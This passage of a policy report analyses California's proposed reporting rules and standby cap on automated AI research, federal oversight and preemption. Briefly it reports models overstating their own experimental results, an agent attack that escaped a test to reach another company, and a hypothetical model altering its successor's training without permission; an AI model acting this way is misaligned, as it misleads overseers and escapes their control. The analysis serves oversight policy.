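GovOps would require large frontier developers to report every quarter on three things, and an IVO with access to the company would verify the numbers:

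- the computing power they use for automated AI research
- the training data for their models
- the share of research that AI does

A report on computing power alone could mislead officials. Here are two quarterly reports from an invented developer:

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of computing power used for automated AI research | 8% | 9% |
| Share of new training data written by AI | 30% | 55% |
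| Share of research projects led by AI | 20% | 45% |

The computing figure has barely changed, but people now lead 55% of the projects, down from 80%, and AI has written more than half of the next model's training data. An official who saw all three figures would know to ask who is checking that data.

The other half of the proposal is standby authority to cap automated AI research. The state could use this power once such research created a material risk of catastrophe, for example by limiting the share of computing power that a developer may devote to it. GovOps writes, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." AI Special Session's *Newsom*, a campaign page, quotes this line but asks lawmakers to impose a cap now.

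Under GovOps's proposal, developers could automate as much research as they liked until officials found that the risk had become too great, and even then the state might only limit the amount. Some readers thought the proposal went further. Charlie Bullock of LawAI wrote approvingly that the state was "BANNING RECURSIVE SELF-IMPROVEMENT", in an informal post that the Governor of California reprinted. That description is wrong, because a ban would forbid the practice from the day the law took effect.

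Lawmakers have since introduced milder and stricter versions of the idea. Senator Josh Becker's SB 27 would limit the share of computing power that the largest laboratories devote to RSI and make them wait before using a new model internally to train others, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Cal OES would review both limits every quarter. Another bill in the package comes much closer to Bullock's description. It would impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

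### How far automation has gone

Anyone deciding whether to use the power would want to know how much AI research is already automated. Three measurements of this from September and October 2026 at first seem incompatible.

In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and Anthropic's own models rated how much of the work it had led. The estimate covers real work inside a leading laboratory, which no outside test can do. But outsiders can't repeat it, and the models that gave the ratings are the same kind of system as the one they rated.

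In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured one skill they call experimental research taste. They gave a model a research problem and let it design experiments, see the results and design more. The same coding agent ran every model's experiments, so a model gained nothing from being a better programmer. The benchmark has eight open-ended tasks typical of frontier AI research. They recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the standard.

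The taste score is the computing power the best expert needed to reach a result, divided by the computing power the model needed to match it. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, so it needed about 43% as much computing power as the expert. Across 20 models released since 2023, the efficiency of the leading ones doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months after that.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It tested whether a model could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently invented. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The models could run experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5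 achieved 2%. Neither had seen the paper about the method. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent one.

The results differ mainly because they cover different stages of research. At Anthropic, Claude can lead a project that a person has already judged worth doing. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problem, and the model only had to investigate it efficiently. Epoch AI also left the model to find the idea, and it did badly at that. The results can't be averaged into one level of automation either, because one is a share of a company's work, another is a ratio of computing power and the third is a fraction of an improvement.

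Each measurement has a weakness. Epoch AI compared the models with a single human invention, and another might have been easier or harder to match. Jaffe and Sherburn keep their tasks secret so that future models can't train on them, but this also stops outsiders from checking them. Anthropic's estimate probably needs the most caution, because Epoch AI found that the models overstated their results when they wrote them up, and a model that rates another model's work may overrate it too.

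Other evidence supports the view that AI is good at carrying out research and less good at directing it:

- Claude writes over 90% of Anthropic's code, according to The Decoder. Yet Anthropic's August risk report put its research at less than twice the speed it would have without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).
- When METR assessed the risks from agents inside four frontier laboratories, it saw no sign that any laboratory left research priorities or budgets to them, as *rTaste* reports.
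- In *rTaste* itself, agents read a recent paper, proposed five cheap follow-up experiments and forecast which would succeed. They were less good at judging their own proposals, and an agent that is confidently wrong about its experiments wastes the budget even if it runs them perfectly.
- Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that the group sets for an employee.

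The speed-up formula helps reconcile Anthropic's two figures. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with projects that people lead, so the real speed-up is probably larger, but it could easily be less than twofold.

None of this amounts to RSI in California's sense, but AI's research abilities are improving quickly. At difficult points in real research sessions, Claude matched a human researcher's judgment about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these abilities were also becoming harder to measure. Mowshowitz thinks RSI could be less than a year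 away. The Epoch AI result is evidence against such a short timeline, though a trend of doubling every three months could make an October test out of date by spring.

### The arithmetic of a cap

A cap on computing power limits what goes into automated research, but the state is really concerned about what comes out. Jaffe and Sherburn treat experimental taste as a multiplier on computing power, which gives a simple relation:

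research output = computing power × efficiency

If efficiency doubles every three months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/3) in t months, or 2^4 = 16 in a year. Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power and the state lets it use 10% for automated research.

| Month | Efficiency | Output under a fixed 10% cap | Cap that would keep output at its first level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 10% |
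| 3 | 2 | 20 | 5% |
| 6 | 4 | 40 | 2.5% |
| 9 | 8 | 80 | 1.25% |
| 12 | 16 | 160 | 0.625% |

The developer has obeyed the same cap all year, yet it gets 16 times as much research from its 10 units. If its total computing power also doubles over the year, the 10% cap allows 20 units, and research output is 32 times the original level.

The factor of 16 depends on several assumptions. Jaffe and Sherburn give a 95% confidence interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months for the doubling time. At 5.0 months, efficiency grows about fivefold in a year, and at 1.7 months it grows about 133-fold. The fast trend is also less than a year old and comes from only eight tasks. It may not hold for experiments that need a full-size training run, which better taste cannot make smaller. Finally, 16 times as much experimental work does not mean 16 times as much progress, since many experiments repeat or slightly refine earlier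 ones.

The illustration also leaves out the effect of the cap itself. Better models raise efficiency, and automated research helps produce better models. A cap that slowed every leading developer would therefore slow the doubling too, and 16 would be too high. If the cap covered only some developers, the others would keep producing better models, which a capped developer might be able to use for its research.

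Even with these reservations, lawmakers shouldn't write into law a permanent percentage or a schedule that halves the cap every quarter. If efficiency went back to doubling every 14 months, that schedule would unintentionally cut the developer's output to about 11% of its original level within a year. It would be better to set out the purpose and the method in the law and let an agency choose the number.

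The agency would need a fast procedure for changing the cap. An ordinary California regulation takes most of a year to change, and output under the old cap could grow tenfold or more in that time. With the quarterly reviews in Becker's bill, output would roughly double between reviews.

The waiting period in SB 27 would instead delay developers' use of new models for research. If they had to wait three months, they would always be working with models one doubling behind, so their output would be about half of what it could be. That output would still grow at the same rate if new models kept arriving at the same pace. The more important benefit might be that auditors would have three months to examine a model before it influenced its successor.

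### What counts as research by AI

Khan argues that a duty to monitor recursive self-improvement can't bind anyone until there is an agreed way to measure it, and there is none. For example, a researcher might want to know why a model fails at long calculations. An AI system suggests five experiments, the researcher picks two, and the system runs them and writes up the results. The AI did perhaps 95% of the work by hours, but the researcher asked the question and chose the experiments, so one company might report the project as led by AI and another as led by a human.

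The objection is strong against a cap on "the share of research done by AI" but much weaker against a cap on computing power, which developers already measure because it is so expensive. A company's systems normally record which account started a job, how many chips it used and how long it ran, so an auditor can see which jobs agents started. Jobs that an agent designed and a person launched, or the reverse, are hard to classify.

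The state could settle many of these cases with a simple rule, such as counting a job as automated if an agent chose its main settings. The rule would be somewhat arbitrary, but every company would report on the same basis, and the state could meaningfully compare figures from one quarter to the next. For the other two lines of the quarterly report, rough figures are enough for the state to ask questions, but not to justify a penalty.

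### Relabelling and moving the work

A cap would give developers a reason to relabel automated research. A company could have an employee approve every experiment and then describe the work as human-led. An employee who approves 200 experiments in an eight-hour day spends an average of 2.4 minutes on each. An auditor with the approval records would notice this quickly, provided the rule depended on who made the decisions and not just on who recorded the approvals.

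Becker's bill would make developers divide their computing power into risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Research would be easier to hide in the customer category, because a developer's research agents can use the same service that customers do. Independent evaluators would have to trace a sample of the customer traffic to check that it came from real customers.

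A cap set as a share of a developer's chips also rises when the developer adds chips for other purposes. With a million chips and a 10% cap, a developer may use 100,000 for automated research. If it adds 500,000 chips to serve customers, it may use 150,000, even though the research is no less dangerous. According to Mowshowitz, Roon, a pseudonymous commentator on AI, likes other parts of SB 27 but is worried about fractional caps. An absolute limit on computing power for automated research would avoid this problem, but it would be harder on a company that had just won many customers and needed more research to serve them well. Lawmakers could apply whichever limit was lower.

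Developers could easily move the work out of California if the cap applied only to buildings in the state. Much of the computing power that Californian laboratories use is already in other states, and engineers in San Francisco can run experiments in Texas as easily as in San Jose. The cap therefore has to apply to the developer, wherever its chips are. It should also count research by affiliates, or a company could move the agents to a new subsidiary in Nevada. A developer could still move its headquarters and researchers, but that is an expensive way to avoid a cap that may never come into force.

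Competition is the more serious concern. White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* quotes Becker as saying that "the race dynamic is fueling nonstop acceleration". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke beside Becker, said companies skip basic safety practices because they are afraid of falling behind. If they are right, some of the leading developers might welcome a cap that applied equally to all of them, and Anthropic has itself called for the world to have an option to slow down. But the same argument counts against a cap that California can enforce on its own laboratories and not on their foreign competitors, which would gain time to catch up and might take less care. California can reduce this risk by holding the power in reserve while it looks for partners, which is one practical advantage of a standby power over an immediate cap.

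### Safety research under a cap

A cap on automated AI research could also slow safety research, which is the work most likely to make the cap unnecessary. Researchers who try to make AI safer use the same agents and chips as those who try to make it more capable. Suppose a developer uses 20 units of computing power for automated research, 4 on safety and 16 on capabilities, and the state caps the total at 10. If the company cuts both by half, safety research falls to 2 units.

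The same cap would work better if the law protected the 4 units for safety, because capabilities research would then fall from 16 units to 6. Becker's bill similarly lets Cal OES require that a minimum share of computing power go to risk mitigation.

Exempting safety research gives companies a reason to label other research as safety work. Some research also serves both purposes. For example, teaching a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and a better product. Auditors could allow the exemption only for projects with a stated safety purpose and ask for the results afterwards. Requiring companies to share the results with other developers would help more, because a company is unlikely to disguise its most valuable research as safety work if it then has to give it away. Companies would have to share some results privately, such as a new way to get around safeguards.

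### What could justify using the power

A "material risk of catastrophe" is too general to guide an official who has to decide whether to restrict some of the world's most valuable companies. Lawmakers could list evidence that would count towards it:

- AI systems lead most of a developer's research, and people review only a small part of it.
- Models repeatedly match recent human inventions in outside tests like Epoch AI's.
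- A developer puts new models to work on research before anyone has had time to test them.
- An auditor finds that a model changed its successor's training without permission.

Unauthorised changes to a successor should carry the most weight, because they would show that control had already started to fail. A high share of automated research is weaker evidence. A company whose agents lead 80% of its projects may be quite safe if people understand and check the results, and one at 40% may be unsafe if nobody reads them. The quarterly reports would therefore be more useful if they also included how much of the automated work people had reviewed, which is not among the three items GovOps lists.

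Quarterly evidence is also slow to reach officials. Suppose agents take over a large part of a developer's research in January. The quarter ends in March, the company files its report in April, the IVO verifies it in May and officials decide in June. By then the evidence is almost six months old, and on the TasteVal trend the agents are nearly four times as efficient. AI Special Session warns more generally that by the time the danger is clear, it may be too late.

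The delay is a good reason to change the reports but a weaker reason to impose a cap immediately. Developers could notify the state within days of crossing a set level instead of waiting for the end of the quarter. Cal OES could draft an order in advance and test with each developer whether its systems can hold research to a given limit. An immediate cap would have to rely on figures that each company calculates in its own way. It would also come at a time when the models that Epoch AI tested fairly could manage only 15% of one human invention. But if lawmakers create the standby power without faster notice and advance preparation, the campaign's objection will be hard to answer.

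A cap also needs a way to end. SB 27 would require Cal OES to make findings and consider less burdensome options before setting a cap. Lawmakers could require the same findings every quarter, so that a cap would lapse unless officials could use recent reports to show why it was still necessary for that developer.

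## The federal gap and the threat of preemption

In the November release from the Governor of California, Newsom defends the recommendations partly by accusing the federal government of a "reckless failure to create any form of meaningful AI oversight or accountability" and saying that President Trump leaves regulation to the companies. If he is wrong about the lack of federal oversight, California may be about to duplicate federal work. Congress could also preempt California's rules without replacing them, even if he is right.

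### The June executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had powerful hacking abilities. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a review with three steps:

1. Federal agencies develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cybersecurity.
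2. The director of the National Security Agency, which collects electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the two sides choose together.

A developer can decline to take part. Trump also ruled out reading this part of the order as authorizing any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

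Even so, the order gives the federal government a capacity that California lacks. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that a mandatory system would need to build on a government benchmark for dangerous abilities. Federal testers can also use secret intelligence about real cyberattacks, which California auditors are unlikely to see.

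However, the review measures only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking might never qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that major developers might decline to take part and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. Trump provided no new money for the work, and no one can sue to make the agencies do it, because the order creates no enforceable rights.

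### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they met the deadline, but that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). A lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy produced 132 pages of government records, but these revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

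Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If the government published its test questions, developers could train their models to pass, and attackers would learn what officials were worried about. But these risks don't justify hiding the rules for which models it reviews. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a threshold for computing power or capability, so developers would know whether the review applied to them.

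The arrangement may also be less voluntary than the order implies. Two weeks after the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models offline in June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a wider launch in early July. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing without a law authorizing it.

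The center is a left-leaning think tank and a consistent critic of Trump, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had already described the same system as involuntary preapproval. Neither think tank can show that OpenAI would have refused the request if Anthropic had kept its models online. Still, OpenAI had just watched a competitor lose two products within hours, so it had good reason to treat the request as an order.

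### The accord and its December deadlines

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. The companies made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but the accord included no dates.

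In October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on deadlines, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company will do the following:

- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
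- **By 31 January 2027:** put minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This kind of access led to the Hugging Face attack. The accord also has a faster timeline than California, where GovOps has until May 2027 just to publish its criteria for auditors.

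But a company can meet the audit deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor because, as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company also hires its own auditor, an arrangement that worked badly for pollution audits in Gujarat.

The White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Until it does, a broken promise might have more serious consequences in a California court than in Washington. Bonta is already suing OpenAI in a California court, partly for failing to follow its own policies.

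### How much oversight this amounts to

| Federal measure | Does it bind companies? | Who checks? | What is public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | No | The National Security Agency decides which models are covered | The order, but not the tests |
| August framework | Not formally | Federal security agencies | Some records released after a lawsuit |
| Super Intelligence Force | No | Its members are federal officials | Its leaders and the deadlines it has agreed |
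| September accord | No | Auditors hired by the companies, and the companies' own boards | The commitments and their dates |
| Export controls, as used in June | Yes | The Commerce Department | The restriction, but not the detailed reasons for it |

Federal oversight does exist, despite Newsom's claim that there is none. The administration delayed one leading model and took two others off the market, which California has no power to do. Newsom's complaint about accountability is much stronger, because nobody outside the government and the companies can see the rules or tell whether officials apply them equally.

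The federal measures also leave out much of what GovOps proposes. None requires a developer to report a loss of control within a set time, give auditors ongoing access, or disclose how much of its research is done by AI.

### Three ways to displace a state law

Preemption rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which places the Constitution, federal laws and treaties above state law. Congress, a federal agency or a court can end a state AI law, but each must meet different requirements to do so.

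**An act of Congress** is the most powerful method of preemption. Congress can expressly forbid states to regulate a subject. Even without an express ban, federal law overrides a state rule if a company can't obey both, if the state rule obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve, or if federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves no room for the states. Suppose Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident and California gave them 48 hours. A company could obey both laws by reporting within 48 hours, so California's rule would probably survive unless Congress had meant to stop states from setting shorter deadlines.

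**An agency rule** can also preempt state law, but only within the authority Congress has given the agency. When the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) repealed its net neutrality rules in 2017, it also barred states from making their own. A federal appeals court struck down that bar in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019) because the agency lacked the authority to impose it. California's net neutrality law later survived a challenge by internet providers. Congress has given no agency general authority over AI models, so a rule preempting SB 53 would face the same difficulty.

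**A constitutional challenge** needs no federal statute or regulation, but a court must agree that the state law violates the Constitution, for instance by restricting speech or burdening trade between states. A company can bring the challenge, and in some cases so can the Justice Department.

Executive orders are not on this list because they are neither statutes nor treaties. President George W. Bush once instructed state courts to reconsider the cases of 51 Mexican nationals, as an international court had required. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that he could not override Texas's rules of criminal procedure on his own. An order against state AI laws would have even less support, because Bush could cite a treaty.

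The same limit applies to federal safety rules. As Just Security argues, a president could not create a mandatory licensing system for AI without authority from Congress, and courts would quickly block an attempt.

### What the administration has achieved against state laws

In 2025, Congress considered preempting state AI regulation through a moratorium in Trump's spending package, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. After further attempts failed, Trump issued an executive order on 11 December 2025. The order directs several agencies to act against state AI laws (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*).

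The Justice Department was to form an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states. The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026, according to the legal publisher Mondaq, and to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. Trump also told the FCC and the Federal Trade Commission to look for ways to override state rules.

These are instructions to start using agency rules and lawsuits, and they do not themselves repeal any law. The Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. That law covers AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending, so a ruling on it would not settle whether California can regulate catastrophic risk.

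SB 53 took effect three weeks after Trump's order and remains in force. California and Illinois have since passed further AI laws, and Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that state lawmakers from both parties said they had no plans to stop. The order may still have discouraged some states from acting, particularly ones that need the broadband money, but it is hard to know how many bills were never introduced because of it.

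### The bills in Congress

Three federal proposals bear directly on California's plans.

| Proposal | What it would require | Effect on state law | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Large developers would address and disclose catastrophic risks and undergo audits twice a year | A three-year ban on state laws "targeting the development of AI models" | A discussion draft, parts of which became the FRONTIER Act |
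| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Audits and transparency reports for frontier developers | As introduced, a ban on "new substantive obligations" in three areas | Introduced in July; a promised revision has no text yet |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Developers would keep the ability to stop their systems and obey federal shutdown orders | No preemption clause in Broadband Breakfast's summary | In the House Homeland Security Committee |

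The Great American AI Act would do the most damage to California's framework. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page draft on 4 June. For three years, states could neither pass nor enforce laws on developing AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That would suspend most of SB 53 and almost everything GovOps recommends.

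California would get something in return, since the federal audits would be mandatory. Obernolte said the aim was a clear national framework that encourages innovation and protects people from emerging risks, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). But Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

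In July the two sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from the draft. It bans new state obligations on risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). Because the ban covers only new obligations, it could leave SB 53's existing duties in place while blocking GovOps's mandatory auditors and 48-hour deadline. Shutdown orders and a cap on automated research fall outside the three areas, so states might still be able to impose them. Developers would probably argue, though, that disclosing their research computing is a form of risk transparency.

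Trahan published a different plan on 19 November, the day after GovOps released its report. The plan would preempt weaker state laws and keep more protective ones, "to create a federal floor". This would suit California, but someone would have to decide which laws are more protective. A 48-hour deadline is stricter than a 15-day one, but it is much harder to rank a state system with on-site auditors against a federal one with fewer visits and tougher tests.

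The AI Kill Switch Act is the federal bill closest to GovOps's shutdown proposal. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days after enactment to write rules on shutdown capability. Companies would have to report covered incidents within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials.

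The bill covers a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million and an operator that offers it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Like SB 53's revenue test, the earnings requirement would exclude a well-funded laboratory with little income, which GovOps's spending test is meant to cover.

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, but the bill might not have applied to that attack. It covers only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began inside a test. Lawyers could argue that the attack moved outside the test once the agents reached another company. Even then, the bill would not have covered one of the two models, because that model was not available to customers.

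Lieu hopes to pass the bill in the weeks before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will control the House from January, and Lieu will be one of their leaders. He opposes federal standards that stop states from setting stricter ones, and he is drafting a separate bill that would set minimum federal standards for testing, auditing and disclosure. A House majority for complete preemption therefore looks less likely in 2027 than it did in 2025.

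A compromise that overrides some of California's rules is still possible. Lieu accepted in December 2025 that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress had set a "reasonable standard", according to Broadband Breakfast. Trump would also normally have to sign the bill, and he could demand broader preemption in return.

### A state order that stops a national model

If Congress does nothing, developers can still challenge California under the Commerce Clause, which lets Congress regulate trade between states. Courts have long held that the clause also stops states from discriminating against that trade or burdening it too heavily. An emergency order to a company in San Francisco would switch off a model for customers in Ohio, who have no vote in California.

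California's best precedent is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California voters had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in pens too small to turn around in. Almost all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere bore nearly all the cost. They argued that California could not use its market to control how people farmed in Iowa.

The Supreme Court upheld the law. It rejected the idea that large practical effects outside a state make that state's law almost automatically invalid, since many ordinary state laws have such effects. The doctrine is mainly meant to prevent protectionism, and California treated its own farmers the same as those from other places.

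An emergency shutdown order looks easier to defend. California would be restricting its own most valuable companies, which is the opposite of protectionism, and regulating work that those companies do or direct within the state. If a packing plant in Salinas were shipping contaminated lettuce to all 50 states, California officials could close it without the other states' permission.

But an Iowa farmer could keep the old pens and sell the pork in Ohio, while a developer under a full shutdown order would have to stop serving Ohio too. In *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), the Court struck down an Illinois law that let a state official block a company takeover nationwide, partly because the burden on other states outweighed the local benefit. Developers would argue that a California official who can block a model nationwide has much the same power.

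Under the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), courts consider whether a state law's burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its benefits. The justices in *Ross* disagreed about how to apply the test, but six of them thought courts should keep using some form of it.

Suppose an order costs customers and businesses outside California $100 million in a week. If the model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $50 billion of damage in California that week, the expected benefit is $500 million, five times the cost. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected benefit falls to $5 million, a twentieth of the cost. No judge would have such exact figures, but whether the order survives could depend on how well officials documented the danger.

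An order against a developer with no operations in California would be harder to defend in court. The Court in *Ross* described the Illinois law in *Edgar* as directly regulating transactions by people with no connection to the state. California could make a Texas developer stop offering its model to Californians, much as it restricted pork sales, but that wouldn't stop agents on a server in Tennessee from attacking a hospital in Fresno. Lawmakers could allow full shutdown orders against companies that train or run models in California and limit orders against other companies to the Californian market. They should also exempt models that federal agencies run themselves, because a state generally can't control the federal government's operations.

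A short, well-documented order against a California developer would probably survive a Commerce Clause challenge. A long order based on weak evidence could well fail, as could a permanent power to stop models that have little connection to the state. Congress could remove the doubt, because it may authorize states to burden interstate trade. A federal law that set minimum standards and expressly allowed state shutdown orders would therefore protect California from both this challenge and preemption.

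### One rulebook or a federal floor

Before his December 2025 order, Trump argued that there must be "only One Rulebook" for the United States to keep its lead in AI (quoted in National Law Review, *Trump's December Surprise Takes Aim at State AI Laws*, 2025). The strictest large state can end up setting the rule for the whole country, leaving people in other states to live with decisions made by officials they can't vote out.

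National security is another reason for federal control. Federal agencies have classified information about foreign hackers and can negotiate with other governments. A California official might shut down a model without knowing that the people defending a power grid in Georgia were using it to fight an attack. A long shutdown would also send customers to foreign developers, over which California has little power.

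The patchwork argument is much stronger against some proposals than others. Different reporting deadlines are a nuisance, but a company can meet all of them by following the shortest. If all 50 states had shutdown powers, though, any model could stay online only as long as the most cautious state allowed. Fifty different caps on automated research would be almost as bad.

Supporters of state action can reply that Congress has had years to act and has not passed a general law on frontier AI safety. California's 2025 expert report on frontier AI argued that good state policy could "maintain critical pathways for federal action" with comparable protection, as Government Technology reported. States can also try out rules that Congress later copies or rejects.

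California's data breach law is an encouraging precedent, up to a point. In 2002 California became the first state to require companies to tell people when hackers stole their personal information, and by 2018 every other state had followed with a similar law. But Congress never replaced these laws with the single, general federal law that businesses wanted, so companies still deal with 50 versions.

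Newsom has called on Congress and Trump to adopt California's framework nationally, or at least to treat it as a floor. Adopting it would give companies common rules and address much of the complaint about a patchwork of state laws. A floor would guarantee a minimum everywhere but let states go further. That would address less of the complaint, but it would protect people better if Congress set a weak standard or was slow to update it.

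Congress could treat the proposals differently. It could set minimum requirements for safety standards, audits and incident reports and let states go further, since stricter state rules in these areas mostly take companies more time and money. Shutdown orders for national models are better suited to a single federal authority, provided that it needs clear evidence to act and faces prompt court review. The Center for American Progress similarly wants Congress to allow temporary federal restrictions on models, with mandatory disclosure and judicial review. If Congress preempted California before creating such an authority, the country would be left with voluntary commitments and the export controls that the Commerce Department used in June.

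## Reactions and the path to legislation

While Congress debates its own bills, California lawmakers have begun turning GovOps's recommendations into legislation. They introduced the first bills on 7 December 2026, four weeks before Newsom hands over to Xavier Becerra. Safety groups support the package, and the largest AI companies have accepted some of the same ideas, though mostly as voluntary or federal measures.

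### Who supports the package

On 19 November, the day after the release, California Governor Gavin Newsom published favorable comments. His office selected them, so they don't show how large the opposition is, but they do show what different supporters value.

AVERI, the nonprofit that promotes auditing of frontier AI, liked the combination of minimum standards set by government and independent checks on whether companies meet them. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigned for SB 813, called the report a "full-throated endorsement of IVOs" but expected disagreements over "logistics, timing, and costs". Charlie Bullock of LawAI had expected the section on kill switches to be "kind of silly" and was pleasantly surprised, but warned that a lot would depend on how lawmakers worded the rules on incident reports. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project praised the proposals for embedded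 auditors and state orders. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported that Woodside wanted Newsom and the Legislature to act now.

Several supporters have a stake in the outcome. Mandatory audits would guarantee customers for the auditing field, although AVERI describes itself as a think tank and does not sell audits. The Secure AI Project is a sponsor of one of the December bills, according to Data Governance Signal. In California, sponsors are outside groups or officials that help write a bill and campaign for it. Gillian Hadfield, one of the four expert advisers, had argued for years that governments should license private organisations to oversee AI, so the report's support for IVOs is not independent confirmation of the idea.

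These interests matter most for claims about audits, such as how many the state needs and what they should cost. They have little bearing on whether the state should be able to shut down a model.

The advisers' comments were more combative than the recommendations. Rob Reich said there was "more oversight of the cafeteria offering sandwiches to employees" at a frontier developer than of its models. This is fair as a remark about inspection, because a health inspector can enter the cafeteria but SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to inspect the developer. Nick Maduros, who runs GovOps, said safety and innovation were "two sides of the same coin". That claim is harder to accept without an estimate of the package's cost, and Newsom had not requested one.

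### Newsom's national audience

Newsom released the report in Washington, D.C., and presented it as a blueprint for state legislation. CalMatters noted that he is widely expected to run for president. In May, *Newsom Is Trying to Have It Both Ways on AI* (Smith, 2026) described him as walking "a very fine political line". For years he had praised California's technology companies as an economic engine, but their products were now starting to disrupt people's lives and jobs.

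A candidate can benefit from looking tough on AI companies without having to run the resulting system. Becerra's administration would have to find the staff, license the auditors and defend the law in court. This doesn't affect the merits of a 48-hour reporting deadline, but it is a reason to rely on the recommendations themselves instead of the governor's description, which in places makes them sound broader than they are.

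### What the AI companies have accepted

The companies' earlier proposals and commitments are the best guide to how they will negotiate. The table compares them with GovOps's package.

| Company | What it has proposed or accepted | Main difference from GovOps's package |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mandatory tests by qualified outsiders, and a government power to block models that the tests show to be too dangerous | Its published terms for evaluators give them less access than an on-site team would have |
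| OpenAI | Third-party monitoring, and public institutions that update safety standards over time | Its blueprint is for a federal system |
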